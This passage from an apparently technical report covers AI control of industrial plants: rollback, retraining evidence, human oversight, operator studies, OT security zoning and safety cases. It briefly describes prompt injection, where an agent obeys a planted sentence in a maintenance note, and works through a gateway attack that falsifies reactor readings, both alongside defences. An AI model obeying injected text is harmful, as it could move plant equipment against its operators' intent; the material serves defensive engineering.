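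Rollback returns the plant to the previous version of the model. The old model, its settings and the software it needs must already be on site, or a failed connection will make rollback impossible. Engineers should test rollback on the hardware-in-the-loop rig with the cloud disconnected. They must also check that the old version can read data the new one wrote.

Rolling back the AI to its previous version does not undo changes in the process. An overheated reactor stays hot until something cools it, so the backup controller has to stabilise it before the old AI takes over. The old version may also be out of date. If the company introduced the new model because the feed had changed, the plant may be better off with its conventional controller until engineers have repaired the new version.

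### What evidence survives retraining

Retraining can change a network's output for any reading, even if its average accuracy improves. Some earlier evidence is still useful because it does not depend on the network's details.

| Evidence from before | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| The network's output stays within 0.02 of 0.05x | Run the verifier again |
| Any controller within that band keeps the reactor below 2.1 °C | Keep it while the assumptions about the plant hold |
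| Failures that an automated search found | Repeat them all, then search for new ones |
| Tests of takeovers and lost connections | Keep them if the network's size, running time and interfaces are the same |
| Commands recorded while the AI ran without acting | Reuse the readings and recalculate the commands |
| Hours of live operation without a failure | Start again from zero |
| Tests of the trip and its valve | Keep them |

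As the first two rows show, the advantage of dividing a proof this way is that only the part about the network has to be repeated, which takes seconds or minutes for a small network.

The most serious loss when a model is retrained is its operating record. Luo and colleagues' cooling system retrained its networks every day, so no version had more than 24 hours of operating experience. By the 3/T rule, 24 hours without a failure only supports a claim that the failure rate is at most one in eight hours. An engineer might argue that consecutive versions are similar enough to share a record, but would need evidence, such as a proven limit on how far their outputs can differ.

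Tu and colleagues use the strictest rule for AI-written code. Any edit cancels all earlier test results, so nobody has to predict which tests a small edit might affect. The system also compares the delivered file with the one it compiled. The rule works because the tests are automatic. Plant operators cannot repeat a six-month trial after every update, so they have to justify each earlier result they keep.

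The same applies to changes outside the model. A new compiler can alter the program, and a new hypervisor or a move to another fog node can alter its timing. The orchestrator's log should therefore record which version ran on which computer, with which settings and for how long. Without that record, engineers cannot tell which failure-free hours came from the current system.

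## Human oversight of autonomous plants

Engineers who put an AI in control of a plant usually expect a person to handle failures that their tests missed. That person needs enough time, reliable information and a way to intervene that still works when other equipment has failed. How much time they need depends on their role.

### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen divide the oversight of AI in critical infrastructure into four modes:

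- Human-in-the-loop: the AI proposes an action and cannot carry it out until a person approves.
- Human-on-the-loop: the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt it or take control.
- Human-in-command: people set goals, safety limits and rules for escalation in advance, and the AI works within them.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: nobody takes part routinely, and fixed constraints and fallbacks keep the system safe.

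In their scheme, people approve decisions such as restoring service after a failure, supervise steady operation and take command in crises. Full automation suits tasks that happen too fast for people to intervene, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds. A plant can use several of these modes at once. The example reactor could adjust its cooling automatically while an engineer approves every new recipe.

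This list leaves out the person who investigates afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes that role by describing oversight as monitoring and intervention on several time scales. In real-time oversight, an operator corrects a single output, for example by opening the reactor's cooling valve. In systemic oversight, engineers study data from days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. An engineer who sees in the logs that the backup took over 19 times in an hour cannot save that batch, but can keep the AI from repeating the fault. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts.

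Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to correct it. Without that control, they are held responsible for harm they cannot prevent. The framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, helps with assigning duties at a plant, but it is not evidence that a particular arrangement prevents accidents.

### From alarm to trip in 29 seconds

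Suppose the reactor's AI stops adding cooling under the full disturbance and the automatic backup fails to take over. The temperature passes the alarm at 5 °C and reaches the trip at 10 °C after

60 ln(13/8) = 29 seconds

An operator has to complete four steps to prevent the trip, and the valve then needs six seconds to take effect. The times in the table are assumptions for an operator already at the right screen.

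| Step | Assumed time | Temperature at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 5 s | 5.7 °C |
| Diagnosing that the cooling has stopped | 10 s | 7.3 °C |
| Deciding to override the AI | 5 s | 8.2 °C |
| Acting: selecting the valve and opening it fully | 5 s | 9.1 °C |
| Valve takes effect | 6 s | trips before this step ends |

The reactor trips two seconds before the cooling arrives. Nobody is hurt if the trip works, but the batch may be lost.

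A faster operator could succeed, though not reliably. Suppose half of all responses take less than 15 seconds and about two thirds take between 7.5 and 30. If response times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for modelling them in humans, 27 per cent would still exceed the 23 seconds the valve leaves for the operator.

Control-room experiments seldom set deadlines as short as 23 seconds. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, asked participants to keep a simulated reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Success at that task is weak evidence that operators could meet a 23-second deadline.

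An earlier alarm would give the operator more time. At 2 °C it would sound 57 seconds before the trip, but a reactor working normally is already at 1.5 °C under the full disturbance, so a half-degree sensor error would cause a false alarm. A better alarm would respond to the missing cooling. If the AI failed with the reactor at 1.5 °C, that alarm could sound 64 seconds before the trip.

### Which decisions can wait for approval

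Human approval of each move is unworkable for the cooling valve. If the AI proposed a new position every ten seconds and each proposal took 20 seconds to check, two people would have to work without a break. The check would also add 20 seconds to the valve's six-second delay. The total of 26 seconds is about the delay at which the control law c = 0.05x becomes unstable, so the check could itself cause oscillation.

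Other decisions about the same reactor can wait, because the PLC keeps the temperature steady in the meantime.

| Decision | Time available | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the feed at the trip limit | 8.5 s before full cooling may no longer be enough | Set the limit in advance |
| Adjust the extra cooling | Less than 20 s, in every cycle | Set the AI's limits in advance |
| Switch from a failed AI to the backup | 64 s from 1.5 °C | Supervise an automatic switch |
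| Return control to the AI | As long as the backup holds the reactor | Approve |
| Change the target temperature or the feed | Minutes to hours | Approve |
| Install a retrained model | Until the next batch | Approve after reviewing the tests |
| Find out why the AI failed | Days | Investigate |

An unanswered proposal goes out of date just as a delayed command does, so it also needs an expiry time. The PLC should check the limits again after approval.

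For AI that only makes recommendations, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using the plant's existing change-management process. Michael Hoffman, who wrote a 2026 survey report on AI threats for the SANS Institute, a cyber security training organisation, wants a person to sign off on safety-related changes. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), he would also place automatic checks between the AI and the controller to reject values outside the equipment's limits and cap how fast values change. These checks can work within a control cycle, but human sign-off is practical only for changes that can wait.

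### Bainbridge's ironies

More time does not help an operator who no longer knows how to run the process. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains this problem, drawing largely on process control. Designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they did not know how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult.

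Automation also removes the practice that such tasks require. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall how a process behaves. An operator who takes over after an alarm has to work out which way the temperatures are moving and what the last valve change did before choosing an action, usually while the process is already behaving abnormally. An operator who had been controlling the plant for the past hour would already know this.

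Monitoring an automated plant is a poor substitute for controlling it. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not attend to a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. She also pointed out that it is difficult for a person to check a computer that was installed because it decides better or faster than people do. The person may be able to judge whether the result looks acceptable, but cannot verify each decision in real time.

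The reactor's risk calculation assumed one dangerous demand every two years. If five crews share the shifts equally, each crew faces one about every ten years. Automation that cut the rate by a factor of ten would lengthen that interval to about 100 years. The remaining demands would be those that every automatic layer before the trip had failed to stop, and hardly any operator would have experienced one.

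Bainbridge concluded that highly automated plants may need to spend more on training. She recommended regular periods of hands-on control, or simulator practice where that is impossible. CISA and ASD's ACSC are also concerned about lost manual skills, and advise plants to train staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. At the reactor, crews could run a few batches each month without the AI. This would keep them in practice and show whether the conventional controller still works.

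### Experiments with AI advice

Amazu and colleagues tested 92 people on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant and analysed data from 87 of them. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. They were divided into four groups with increasing support. The first had a basic alarm system, the second had one that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI that detected faults early, explained their consequences and showed a shortened procedure. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the AI.

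| Scenario | Speed with AI advice | Other results with AI advice | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails (easy) | Faster reaction and recovery | Fewer alarms | No significant change |
| Nitrogen supply fails (medium) | Faster reaction and recovery | More accurate settings, milder consequences | No significant change |
| Cooling control fails, with a flood of alarms (hard) | No significant change in reaction time | More alarms acknowledged | No significant change |

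The AI helped least when an operator would especially need it. However, each of these groups had only 21 people, so the experiment could easily miss a real benefit. If advice cut the error rate from 40 to 20 per cent, an experiment this small would fail to detect the improvement more than half the time.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without AI advice on the same simulator. Those with advice reacted faster and reported a lower workload, but scored lower on situation-awareness questionnaires. Eye tracking showed that during critical alarms they looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the written procedure. This fits Bainbridge's concern that people who follow a computer learn less about the state of the process.

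Abbas and colleagues found lower overall performance with AI when they averaged all three scenarios, but the 2025 paper reports better performance with AI in the two simpler ones. Both papers rate performance largely by recovery time relative to other participants, which is a poor measure of safety. They also share scenarios and several authors, so they are not independent evidence.

### Over-reliance and alarm load

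Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when the available evidence should have led the person to reject it. Researchers can measure it only if they give people some wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended control values as optimal, so participants who followed them closely appeared to perform well. Their results show that people can benefit from correct advice, but not how often they would catch a dangerous error.

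The advice system had one safeguard against such errors. A reinforcement-learning policy calculated an exact setting, and a separate probabilistic model calculated an acceptable range. If the setting fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range. This prevents some bad suggestions from reaching the operator, as long as the policy and the probabilistic model are not wrong in the same way.

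Operators who approve an AI's proposals on a screen can come to over-rely on the AI because its proposals are usually right. Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes per shift and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The operator sees a dangerous proposal about once in ten shifts, and an operator who approves everything unread is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A careful operator would also approve nearly everything, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether operators are checking the proposals. A plant could measure attention by occasionally inserting wrong proposals that the PLC is certain to block and counting how many the operator rejects.

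False alarms teach people to ignore the system. Suppose an AI checks a reactor once a minute and gives a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of checks. That makes about seven false alarms a day, or 216 a month. If a real fault occurs once a month, almost every alarm is false, even if the AI detects every fault. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

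A plant with 100 such monitors would have a false alarm every two minutes on average. If each took a minute to check, operators would spend half their time checking false alarms. A real reactor alarm would often have to wait, and the 29 seconds could pass before anybody looked at it.

Results from Amazu and colleagues' first two groups provide some evidence that reducing this load helps. In the alarm-flood scenario, people with filtered alarms made fewer errors, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, so one or two apparently significant differences could be due to chance. Filtering is still a sensible first step because it costs far less than an AI adviser and adds no new advice to check.

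*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* explores another way to save effort, a display that acknowledges an alarm when the operator looks at it. Participants monitored a simulated chemical plant while keeping a tank between 20 and 60 per cent full. This can save a mouse click, but an operator may look at an alarm without understanding it.

None of these experiments can measure the loss of skill over years. *Intelligent chemical production mode occupational health risk identification, assessment and intervention study* more broadly criticizes control room research for relying mostly on simulations and concentrating on short-term errors. Students who have just learned to use a simulator also may not be representative of operators who have spent ten years monitoring a plant that rarely needs help.

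### What the operator needs when control is distributed

An operator knows where a valve command comes from when there is one PLC in a cabinet, but may not know in a cloud-fog system, where the active controller can move between servers. For the example reactor, a useful display might read: "Fog node B controls the valve. Temperature reading 2 seconds old. Extra cooling will rise from 0.07 to 0.10 in 10 seconds. PLC backup ready."

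The PLC should supply the name of the active controller and the age of the reading, because the orchestrator's records may be wrong after a network failure. If the display loses its connection, it must show a prominent warning, because a reading stuck at 0.4 °C looks like one from a healthy reactor.

How well a system can show what it will do next depends on the type of controller. With model predictive control, the display can show the steps the controller has already planned. A reinforcement-learning policy may produce only the next command, so showing later steps would require simulating the process. For a language-model agent, the display should show the exact command awaiting execution as well as the agent's explanation, because the explanation can be convincing even when the command is wrong.

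Operators must be able to take over using a control that is on site and works without the cloud, the orchestrator or a remote login service. At the reactor, a switch beside the PLC could make the PLC reject all remote commands and apply the control law c = 0.05x, starting from the valve's current position. Most operators would do better to switch to this tested law than to work the valve themselves. The AI should stay locked out until somebody deliberately returns control, and staff should practise the whole procedure with the network disconnected.

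Some plant operators do not yet know whether they need such a switch, and they cannot supervise a command path they have not identified. In Hoffman's survey, 26 per cent of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure whether another 26 per cent could. Help Net Security notes that the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor may each supply part of the connection, with no single party documenting what the combined system can do.

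### How long plants can run by hand

If the automation fails for days, the operators' ability to intervene depends on staffing. A separate SANS Institute survey, presented on 10 November 2026, asked practitioners about running without centralised SCADA or DCS control. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) reports that 15 per cent said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* gives the same 15 and 40 per cent figures and describes the first group as "fully capable".

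The figure is therefore correct as a survey result, but it does not mean that 85 per cent of plants would fail. The 696 respondents assessed themselves, and a plant may be in the 40 per cent because nobody has tried, which is why the large share of "don't know" answers is worrying. Only 29 per cent of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 68 per cent said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

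Security chiefs were more optimistic than the practitioners, though they answered a different question and SANS warns that their sample was smaller. All of the chiefs surveyed expected their plants to keep running if the business IT systems were fully compromised, and 62 per cent expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. But plant managers and front-line staff, who would have to keep the plants running, are required to attend only 58 per cent of the tabletop exercises the chiefs described.

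In an earlier survey in 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56 per cent of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running at reduced capacity or manually during a cyber incident. A plan to run at reduced capacity may cover only a few hours, so the two figures do not show that plants have become less capable.

"Manual" can also mean different things. Controlling the example reactor entirely by hand would require someone to read the temperature and adjust the valve about every ten seconds, or 17,280 times in 48 hours. A person could keep the reactor stable this way for a while, but not for a whole shift. If the PLC still ran c = 0.05x and staff only changed the target and recorded readings, 48 hours would be realistic. CISA and ASD's ACSC allow for both when they ask for a fallback to "traditional automation or manual". A process like this one needs the traditional automation,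 and an exercise should confirm that it works with the central systems switched off.

### Full autonomy or a human in the loop

Jin and colleagues' long-term goal is a fully autonomous industrial system. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety concerns and latency. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

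The best argument for full autonomy is that a human supervisor adds little protection when a process can fail before anyone understands an alarm. A plant that relies on that supervisor may also neglect automatic safeguards. The fast process, which runs 600 times faster than the reactor, would go from alarm to trip in 49 milliseconds. Some sites also have no people present because the work is dangerous or the location is remote. At these sites, an AI with a tested backup and an independent trip can be safer than a person who has to take over unexpectedly. Yokogawa's 35-day trial, with the plant's interlocks still in place, is a practical example.

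The argument for the agencies' advice is that plants can face situations not covered by the training data or the simulator. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI handles uncertainty that statistics can represent, but may behave unpredictably when one failure leads to others in unfamiliar ways. A person can notice a smell, phone the neighbouring plant or decide that production no longer matters. However, stress and too much information also impair human judgement, and these abilities help most when the process leaves time to use them.

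Much of the disagreement disappears when the roles of people and automation are set separately for each decision. Motor speeds, grid balancing and the reactor's cooling suit automatic control, because their limits are measurable and delay is dangerous. Restarting after an unexplained trip, reconnecting a damaged water network or changing a reactor's recipe should wait for human approval, because a wrong action may be hard to undo and the process can stay in a safe state meanwhile. In a reactor 20 times slower than the example, a person could even take part in responding to an alarm, since nearly ten minutes would pass between the alarm and the trip.

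The remaining dispute concerns these slow, serious decisions. Asking for approval does little harm when the process can safely wait, and it gives operators some of the practice that Bainbridge thought they would lose. This holds even if AI eventually makes these decisions better than people do, as an advocate of full autonomy expects. Bosch and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from interviews about AI in software engineering, arguing that more autonomy is not inherently better and has to match the organisation's oversight and skills.

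Some processes suit neither approach. A new reaction may run away within seconds and have too little operating history for anyone to trust an AI with it. Its engineers can use conventional control and change the process itself. If diluting the feed halved both the self-heating and the largest disturbance in the example reactor, the time from alarm to trip would double to 58 seconds, but the reactor would produce less.

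## Security of control spread across plant and cloud

Operators, AI and PLCs all act on the readings they receive. An intruder who can alter one reading may be able to make the controller move a valve to the wrong position without access to the valve.

### From an altered reading to an overheated reactor

Suppose an AI optimiser on a fog node controls the example reactor's extra cooling. The temperature signal reaches it through a gateway, a device that translates sensor signals for the network, and the optimiser sends the PLC commands of 0.05 times the reading. An intruder takes over the gateway and subtracts b degrees from every reading. Under the full disturbance, the temperature stops rising where

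0.05(x − b) − x/60 = 0.05, which gives x = 1.5 + 1.5b

Each degree the intruder subtracts from the reading makes the reactor 1.5 °C hotter. With b = 6, the reactor warms toward 10.5 °C while the altered reading settles at 4.5 °C, just below the alarm. If the trip has its own sensor, it stops the feed in just under two minutes and the company loses a batch. If the trip uses the altered reading, neither the alarm nor the trip responds, and the reactor stays above its trip limit. With b = 8, the valve opens fully only after the reactor has passed 12 °C, and the reaction runs away.

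The PLC accepts every command because each one lies between 0 and 0.25. The risk calculation for the safety layers assumed that the layers fail independently, but an intruder can make several fail at once. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from six other countries, describes gateways as high-value targets because many devices' signals pass through each one.

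### What cloud-fog control adds to protect

Conventional plants have gateways too. Spreading control across fog and cloud adds the items in this table or makes them more important.

| Item | What an intruder could do with it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Remote links | Enter the plant through a supplier's account | One monitored entry point, open only for agreed work |
| Orchestrator | Stop or replace controllers on every server it manages | Protection at least as strict as the controllers' own |
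| Shared servers | Get from a less important program to a controller | Separate servers for critical control |
| Training data | Teach the model a false relationship | Protected records and comparison with independent measurements |
| Model files | Substitute a model that fails in certain conditions | Signed files and limits on the model's output |
| Text that an agent reads | Plant a sentence that the agent treats as an instruction | Fixed data formats and narrow permissions |

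Corrupted training data can keep causing errors after an intrusion ends. If the reactor's readings are 2 °C too high for a month and the plant retrains its model on them, the new model will underestimate the heating by 2/60, or 0.033 °C per second, at every reading. The AI will still cool the reactor too little after engineers repair the gateway. To recover, the plant needs a model from before the intrusion and a record of which data each version used.

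An altered model file may cause trouble only in one rare condition, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include. A digital signature lets the fog node confirm that a file is the one the engineers released. The signature does not help if an intruder changed the model before the engineers signed it, but a limit on the AI's output works whether the change came before or after signing.

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so an agent built on one may follow a sentence in a maintenance note as if an engineer had given the order. CISA and ASD's ACSC list this problem, called prompt injection, among the risks specific to AI. Filters for suspicious sentences are unreliable because an instruction can be phrased in countless ways. It is safer to give the agent numbers and codes in a fixed format where possible, and to assume that some harmful text will still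 get through. The damage then depends on the agent's permissions. An agent in the OperAItor tests, for example, could not have changed a trip limit, whatever text it received.

Many companies lack basic controls on access to AI. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of these, 97 per cent had no proper access controls for AI. The attacks affected business systems rather than plants. Without the same figure for organisations that had no breach, it is impossible to tell how much the missing controls contributed.

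### Redrawing zones by function

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, divides a plant into zones joined by conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. An intruder in one zone can reach the next only through a conduit, where a firewall can block everything that engineers have not explicitly allowed.

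The levels of the old pyramid provided natural borders for these zones. Five levels that communicate only with their neighbours need four connections. If any level can communicate with any other, as in cloud-fog automation, ten connections are possible, and 40 separate tasks could form 780 pairs. Moving tasks is also a problem because many firewall rules identify a program by its server's network address. When the orchestrator moves the optimiser to another server, the firewall either blocks it or needs a rule broad enough to cover every server the optimiser might use.

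Engineers can keep the zones by drawing them around functions instead of levels or machines. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends starting from functional boundaries and making each segment as self-sufficient as possible. For the example reactor, the zones could look like this:

| Zone | Contents | What may cross its border |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Trip sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve | Status messages out, nothing in |
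| Control | PLC, cooling valve and local orchestrator | Readings out, proposed values of c in |
| Optimisation | AI optimiser on a fog node | Readings and approved models in, proposed values of c out |
| Buffer | Copied readings, and new models that await checks | Readings in from the plant, models in from the cloud |
| Cloud | Model training | Copied readings in, new models out |

Each task has its own digital certificate, and the conduits check this certificate instead of the server's address, so the optimiser keeps the same permissions when it moves to another fog node.

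This arrangement makes the orchestrator especially sensitive, since it can start a false optimiser that has a genuine certificate. NCSC advises organisations to manage a system only from a device they trust at least as much as the system itself. By that rule, an orchestrator in a cloud account that office staff can reach should not manage the reactor's controller. A local orchestrator can manage the controller, while the cloud orchestrator handles retraining.

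Shared servers can also weaken the separation between zones. If the optimiser and a virtual PLC run on the same fog node, their messages may never pass through a firewall, and only the hypervisor separates the two tasks. The whole server then needs the level of protection that its most critical task requires, or the tasks need separate servers.

### Data out, commands in

NCSC advises plants to open all connections from the OT side. The plant's firewall can then refuse every incoming connection, which leaves no open port for an intruder to find. Suppliers who need access connect to an intermediary in a buffer network, usually called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), instead of directly to the equipment. For monitoring and training, the plant copies its readings to a database in the DMZ, and outside systems query the copy. A data diode, hardware that can transmit in only one direction, keeps this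 flow one-way even if a firewall is misconfigured.

A cloud controller cannot work through a diode that only lets data leave the plant, because its commands have to come back. If the plant opens an ordinary connection to the cloud instead, there is no standing inbound access, but the reply can still contain a harmful command. Adding a second diode that points inward does not solve this. NCSC calls it an anti-pattern to run two-way communication through a pair of diodes and have software on the trusted side process whatever arrives.

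The same principles conflict more directly with AI control. NCSC wants monitoring, analytics and business systems to observe the plant without being able to command it directly, but an optimiser that moves a valve does command it. A company can make the optimiser advisory, or treat it as a controller and apply the testing and protection that controllers need. The risk is that a company buys an analytics product, later lets it write set-points and never reconsiders which zone it belongs in.

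New models can arrive more safely than live commands because, like other updates, they can wait while a program in the buffer zone checks their signatures.

### Separate identities and refusal at the PLC

If an optimiser logs in with an engineer's account, nobody can tell its records from the engineer's, and an intruder who takes over the optimiser gains all of the engineer's permissions. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise plants to log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. CISA also tells plants not to connect the identity systems of IT and OT directly, because intruders can use shared credentials to get from office computers into the plant.

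Permissions can be as narrow as a single value in a PLC. The reactor's optimiser needs to read x and write a proposed c, but it does not need write access to the alarm limit, the PLC's program or the limits on its own commands.

None of these measures would stop the attack through the gateway, in which a genuine optimiser writes a permitted value under its own identity. The remaining defence is for the PLC to refuse the command. NCSC recommends "known good" checks at boundaries such as the one in front of a PLC. These checks let through only data with the expected structure and values. A check on the rate of change would catch a reading that suddenly fell by 6 °C, since the reactor cannot cool that fast, but it would miss a gradual change.

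A PLC wired directly to the sensor can protect the reactor better. If it limits the optimiser to the small changes to 0.05x allowed at the start of live operation, the reactor stays below 2.1 °C even when false data from the gateway leads the optimiser to request no cooling at all. The intruder would then have to alter the sensor or the PLC, and would still face a trip that uses a separate sensor.

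### The official guidance of 2026

NCSC-NZ's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026), the New Zealand agency's page for the January principles, describes them as goals rather than minimum requirements. The principles begin with a written business case for every connection, which names a senior person responsible for the risk and lists any new dependence on outside services. They end with an isolation plan that the plant tests regularly. Depending on its network, a plant might disconnect the whole site, cut off a single supplier or keep only the outgoing data flow through a diode. Companies with several sites also need a plan for losing something all the sites share, which in cloud-fog automation would include a central orchestrator.

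In April, CISA, the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State published their guide to zero trust. This approach assumes an intruder is already inside the network, so messages from internal addresses get no special trust. The system continuously verifies users, devices and communications. CISA and its partners call the blanket use of IT methods in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible", because old equipment may not support them and interruptions can be dangerous. They accept other protection around such equipment, including firewalls, separate monitoring and physical locks.

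The response to an intrusion also has to suit the process. According to the April guide, an operator might shut down production after finding an intruder in the safety network, but keep it running if the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) followed on 8 October with a sheet on zero trust, mainly for defence and national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the NSA's announcement set no deadline. The sheet lists 84 activities, and organisations can take 26 high-impact steps immediately, according to ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale*. ExecutiveGov also reports that the NSA is concerned that AI inside OT gives intruders more to attack and that attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster.

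### Where checks compete with control deadlines

Every security check adds delay. Suppose each inspection of a message takes 5 ms. The robot axis from the placement example needs 24 ms on a fog node and has a deadline of 50 ms. If its incoming and outgoing messages each pass two inspection points, the total rises to 44 ms. A third point raises it to 54 ms, which misses the deadline. The example reactor can tolerate 26 seconds of delay, so the 30 ms added by three points is negligible. Fast loops should therefore run inside a single zone, with the checks at its border.

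Encryption hides a message, while a signature shows who sent it and that nobody has changed it since. Like the checksum in the black channel, a signature helps detect changes, but an intruder cannot forge it without a secret key. CISA considers signing more important than encryption in most OT, especially where encryption could delay safety-critical messages, but it wants encryption as well for data that enter or leave the control network. If the gateway signs the reactor's readings, an intruder who controls the gateway can sign false ones, so the sensor has to sign them itself, which many older sensors cannot do.

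CISA adds that when messages are signed but not encrypted, an expired certificate will not halt operations, because the messages are still readable. This is true only if the receiver accepts messages that it can no longer verify, so engineers have to decide in advance whether the PLC should do so. The reactor's PLC can reject the command and use c = 0.05x, but a controller without such a fallback may have to accept the message and raise an alarm.

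Automatic defences can do as much harm as an attack. If security software blocks the optimiser and no backup takes over, the reactor can trip in about a minute, just as in an accidental outage. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate warns against letting software respond by itself when the process might be supplying clean water to a military base. Justin Chin of Ping Identity suggests starting new gateways in monitoring-only mode and tightening the rules gradually. He also recommends registering contractors locally in advance so they can still log in when the site loses its connection. Both companies sell access-control products, though here the two men advise using them cautiously.

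In an emergency, staff may need to bypass the normal login. CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable, and NCSC wants every use of it to trigger the security team's most serious alarm.

### Is IEC 62443 enough for embedded AI?

Scott Reynolds, past president of ISA, told Food Engineering that plants following IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that a conduit allows only communication that engineers have explicitly permitted. If a supplier adds an AI feature to a controller and the feature tries to contact an outside server, the firewall blocks it.

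Robert Lee heads Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial operations. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that companies are moving AI into control loops faster than they are learning to protect them. He reports that attackers spent months mapping control loops in US infrastructure, and that in December 2025 a group attacked the systems that manage renewable energy in Poland. He also worries that a plant without records from its OT network will be unable to tell whether an attack, a malfunction or the AI caused an incident.

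Lee's evidence comes largely from his own company, Dragos, which sells the kind of product he recommends. According to Dragos, organisations with comprehensive OT monitoring contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. But companies that pay for such monitoring probably also have more security staff and better backups, so the gap may exaggerate the benefit of monitoring. The Polish attack shows that intruders can reach the kind of system companies want AI to optimise, but Lee does not claim AI played a part in it. Reynolds also has an interest, since ISA helps publish the standard.

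Their claims are compatible, because Reynolds describes plants that follow the standard and Lee describes an industry in which many may not. Reynolds's argument is convincing for an AI feature that does not need to communicate outside its zone. It is weaker for an AI that must send commands outside its zone, because engineers have to permit that connection, and commands based on altered readings can then pass through it too. The standard also cannot protect a connection that nobody has recorded. Some respondents to Hoffman's survey did not know whether their AI could write to control systems, and they would have to find out before drawing the zones Reynolds relies on.

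## The safety case, standards, certification and law

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is the usual tool for combining separate pieces of evidence into a decision. For a reactor that an AI will control, the owner may have a proof for the controller, test records for the trip, drill reports and a list of access rights, but none of these is enough on its own to decide whether the reactor may start.

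### A safety case for the example reactor

Suppose the AI runs on a fog node and a cloud service retrains it. As at the start of live operation, the PLC calculates 0.05x from its own sensor, and the AI can change the result by at most 0.02. The trip and the relief valve are separate from the PLC and the AI. The top claim of the safety case might be that, with this feed, this equipment and this software version, failures of temperature control will cause at most one accident in 10,000 years. This figure is invented, and a real company would set its own from its risk criteria. Five narrower claims support the top claim.

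| Claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller: whatever the AI proposes, the PLC keeps the reactor below 2.1 °C | The calculation for the 0.02 limit, tests with extreme AI commands, measured valve flow | The sensor reads 2 °C too low, so the true limit is 5.1 °C |
| Safety layers: the trip fails in at most 1 demand in 200, whatever caused the demand | Dated tests of the sensor, logic and valve; wiring drawings; a list of who can change the trip limit | One engineering account can change both the AI and the trip limit |
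| Network: if messages are late or missing, the PLC carries on without the AI | Tests with the link cut, the clocks wrong and the orchestrator moving the AI | The PLC program needs a licence check from the cloud |
| People: operators can lock out the AI, and no other claim relies on anyone acting within 29 seconds | Timed drills on every shift with the network disconnected | Only the day shift has practised |
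| Updates: a new version reaches the reactor only after it has passed its tests | Version log, repeated tests, a practised rollback | The supplier can change the model without telling the plant |

With an average of one dangerous demand every two years, the earlier risk calculation gave one accident in 40,000 years, which leaves the top claim some margin. The claim holds as long as the trip fails in no more than 2 per cent of demands. Chance failures account for 0.5 per cent, so no more than about 1.5 per cent of demands may have a cause that also disables the trip.

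Establishing that from operating experience would take about 200 demands without such a linked failure, or 400 years at half a demand a year. The evidence therefore has to come from inspection, which means tracing the cables and power supplies and checking which accounts can reach both systems.

If the PLC's sensor reads low, the claim about the controller fails, but the trip still works. The shared engineering account is a more serious objection because one stolen password could remove two layers of protection at once. A reviewer would do better to spend an extra week looking for shared dependencies like this one than running more tests on the AI.

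The people who write a safety case usually want the plant to run, so someone else should write the objections to it. A named manager then approves the case, rejects it or attaches conditions, for example that the AI stays off while technicians test the safety trip. The approval needs an end date and a list of changes that cancel it. A separate safety case for running the reactor without the AI also helps. If operators later find an unapproved version in a log, they can return to the PLC's own control law at once, without first having to decide whether that is safe.

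### When several companies hold the evidence

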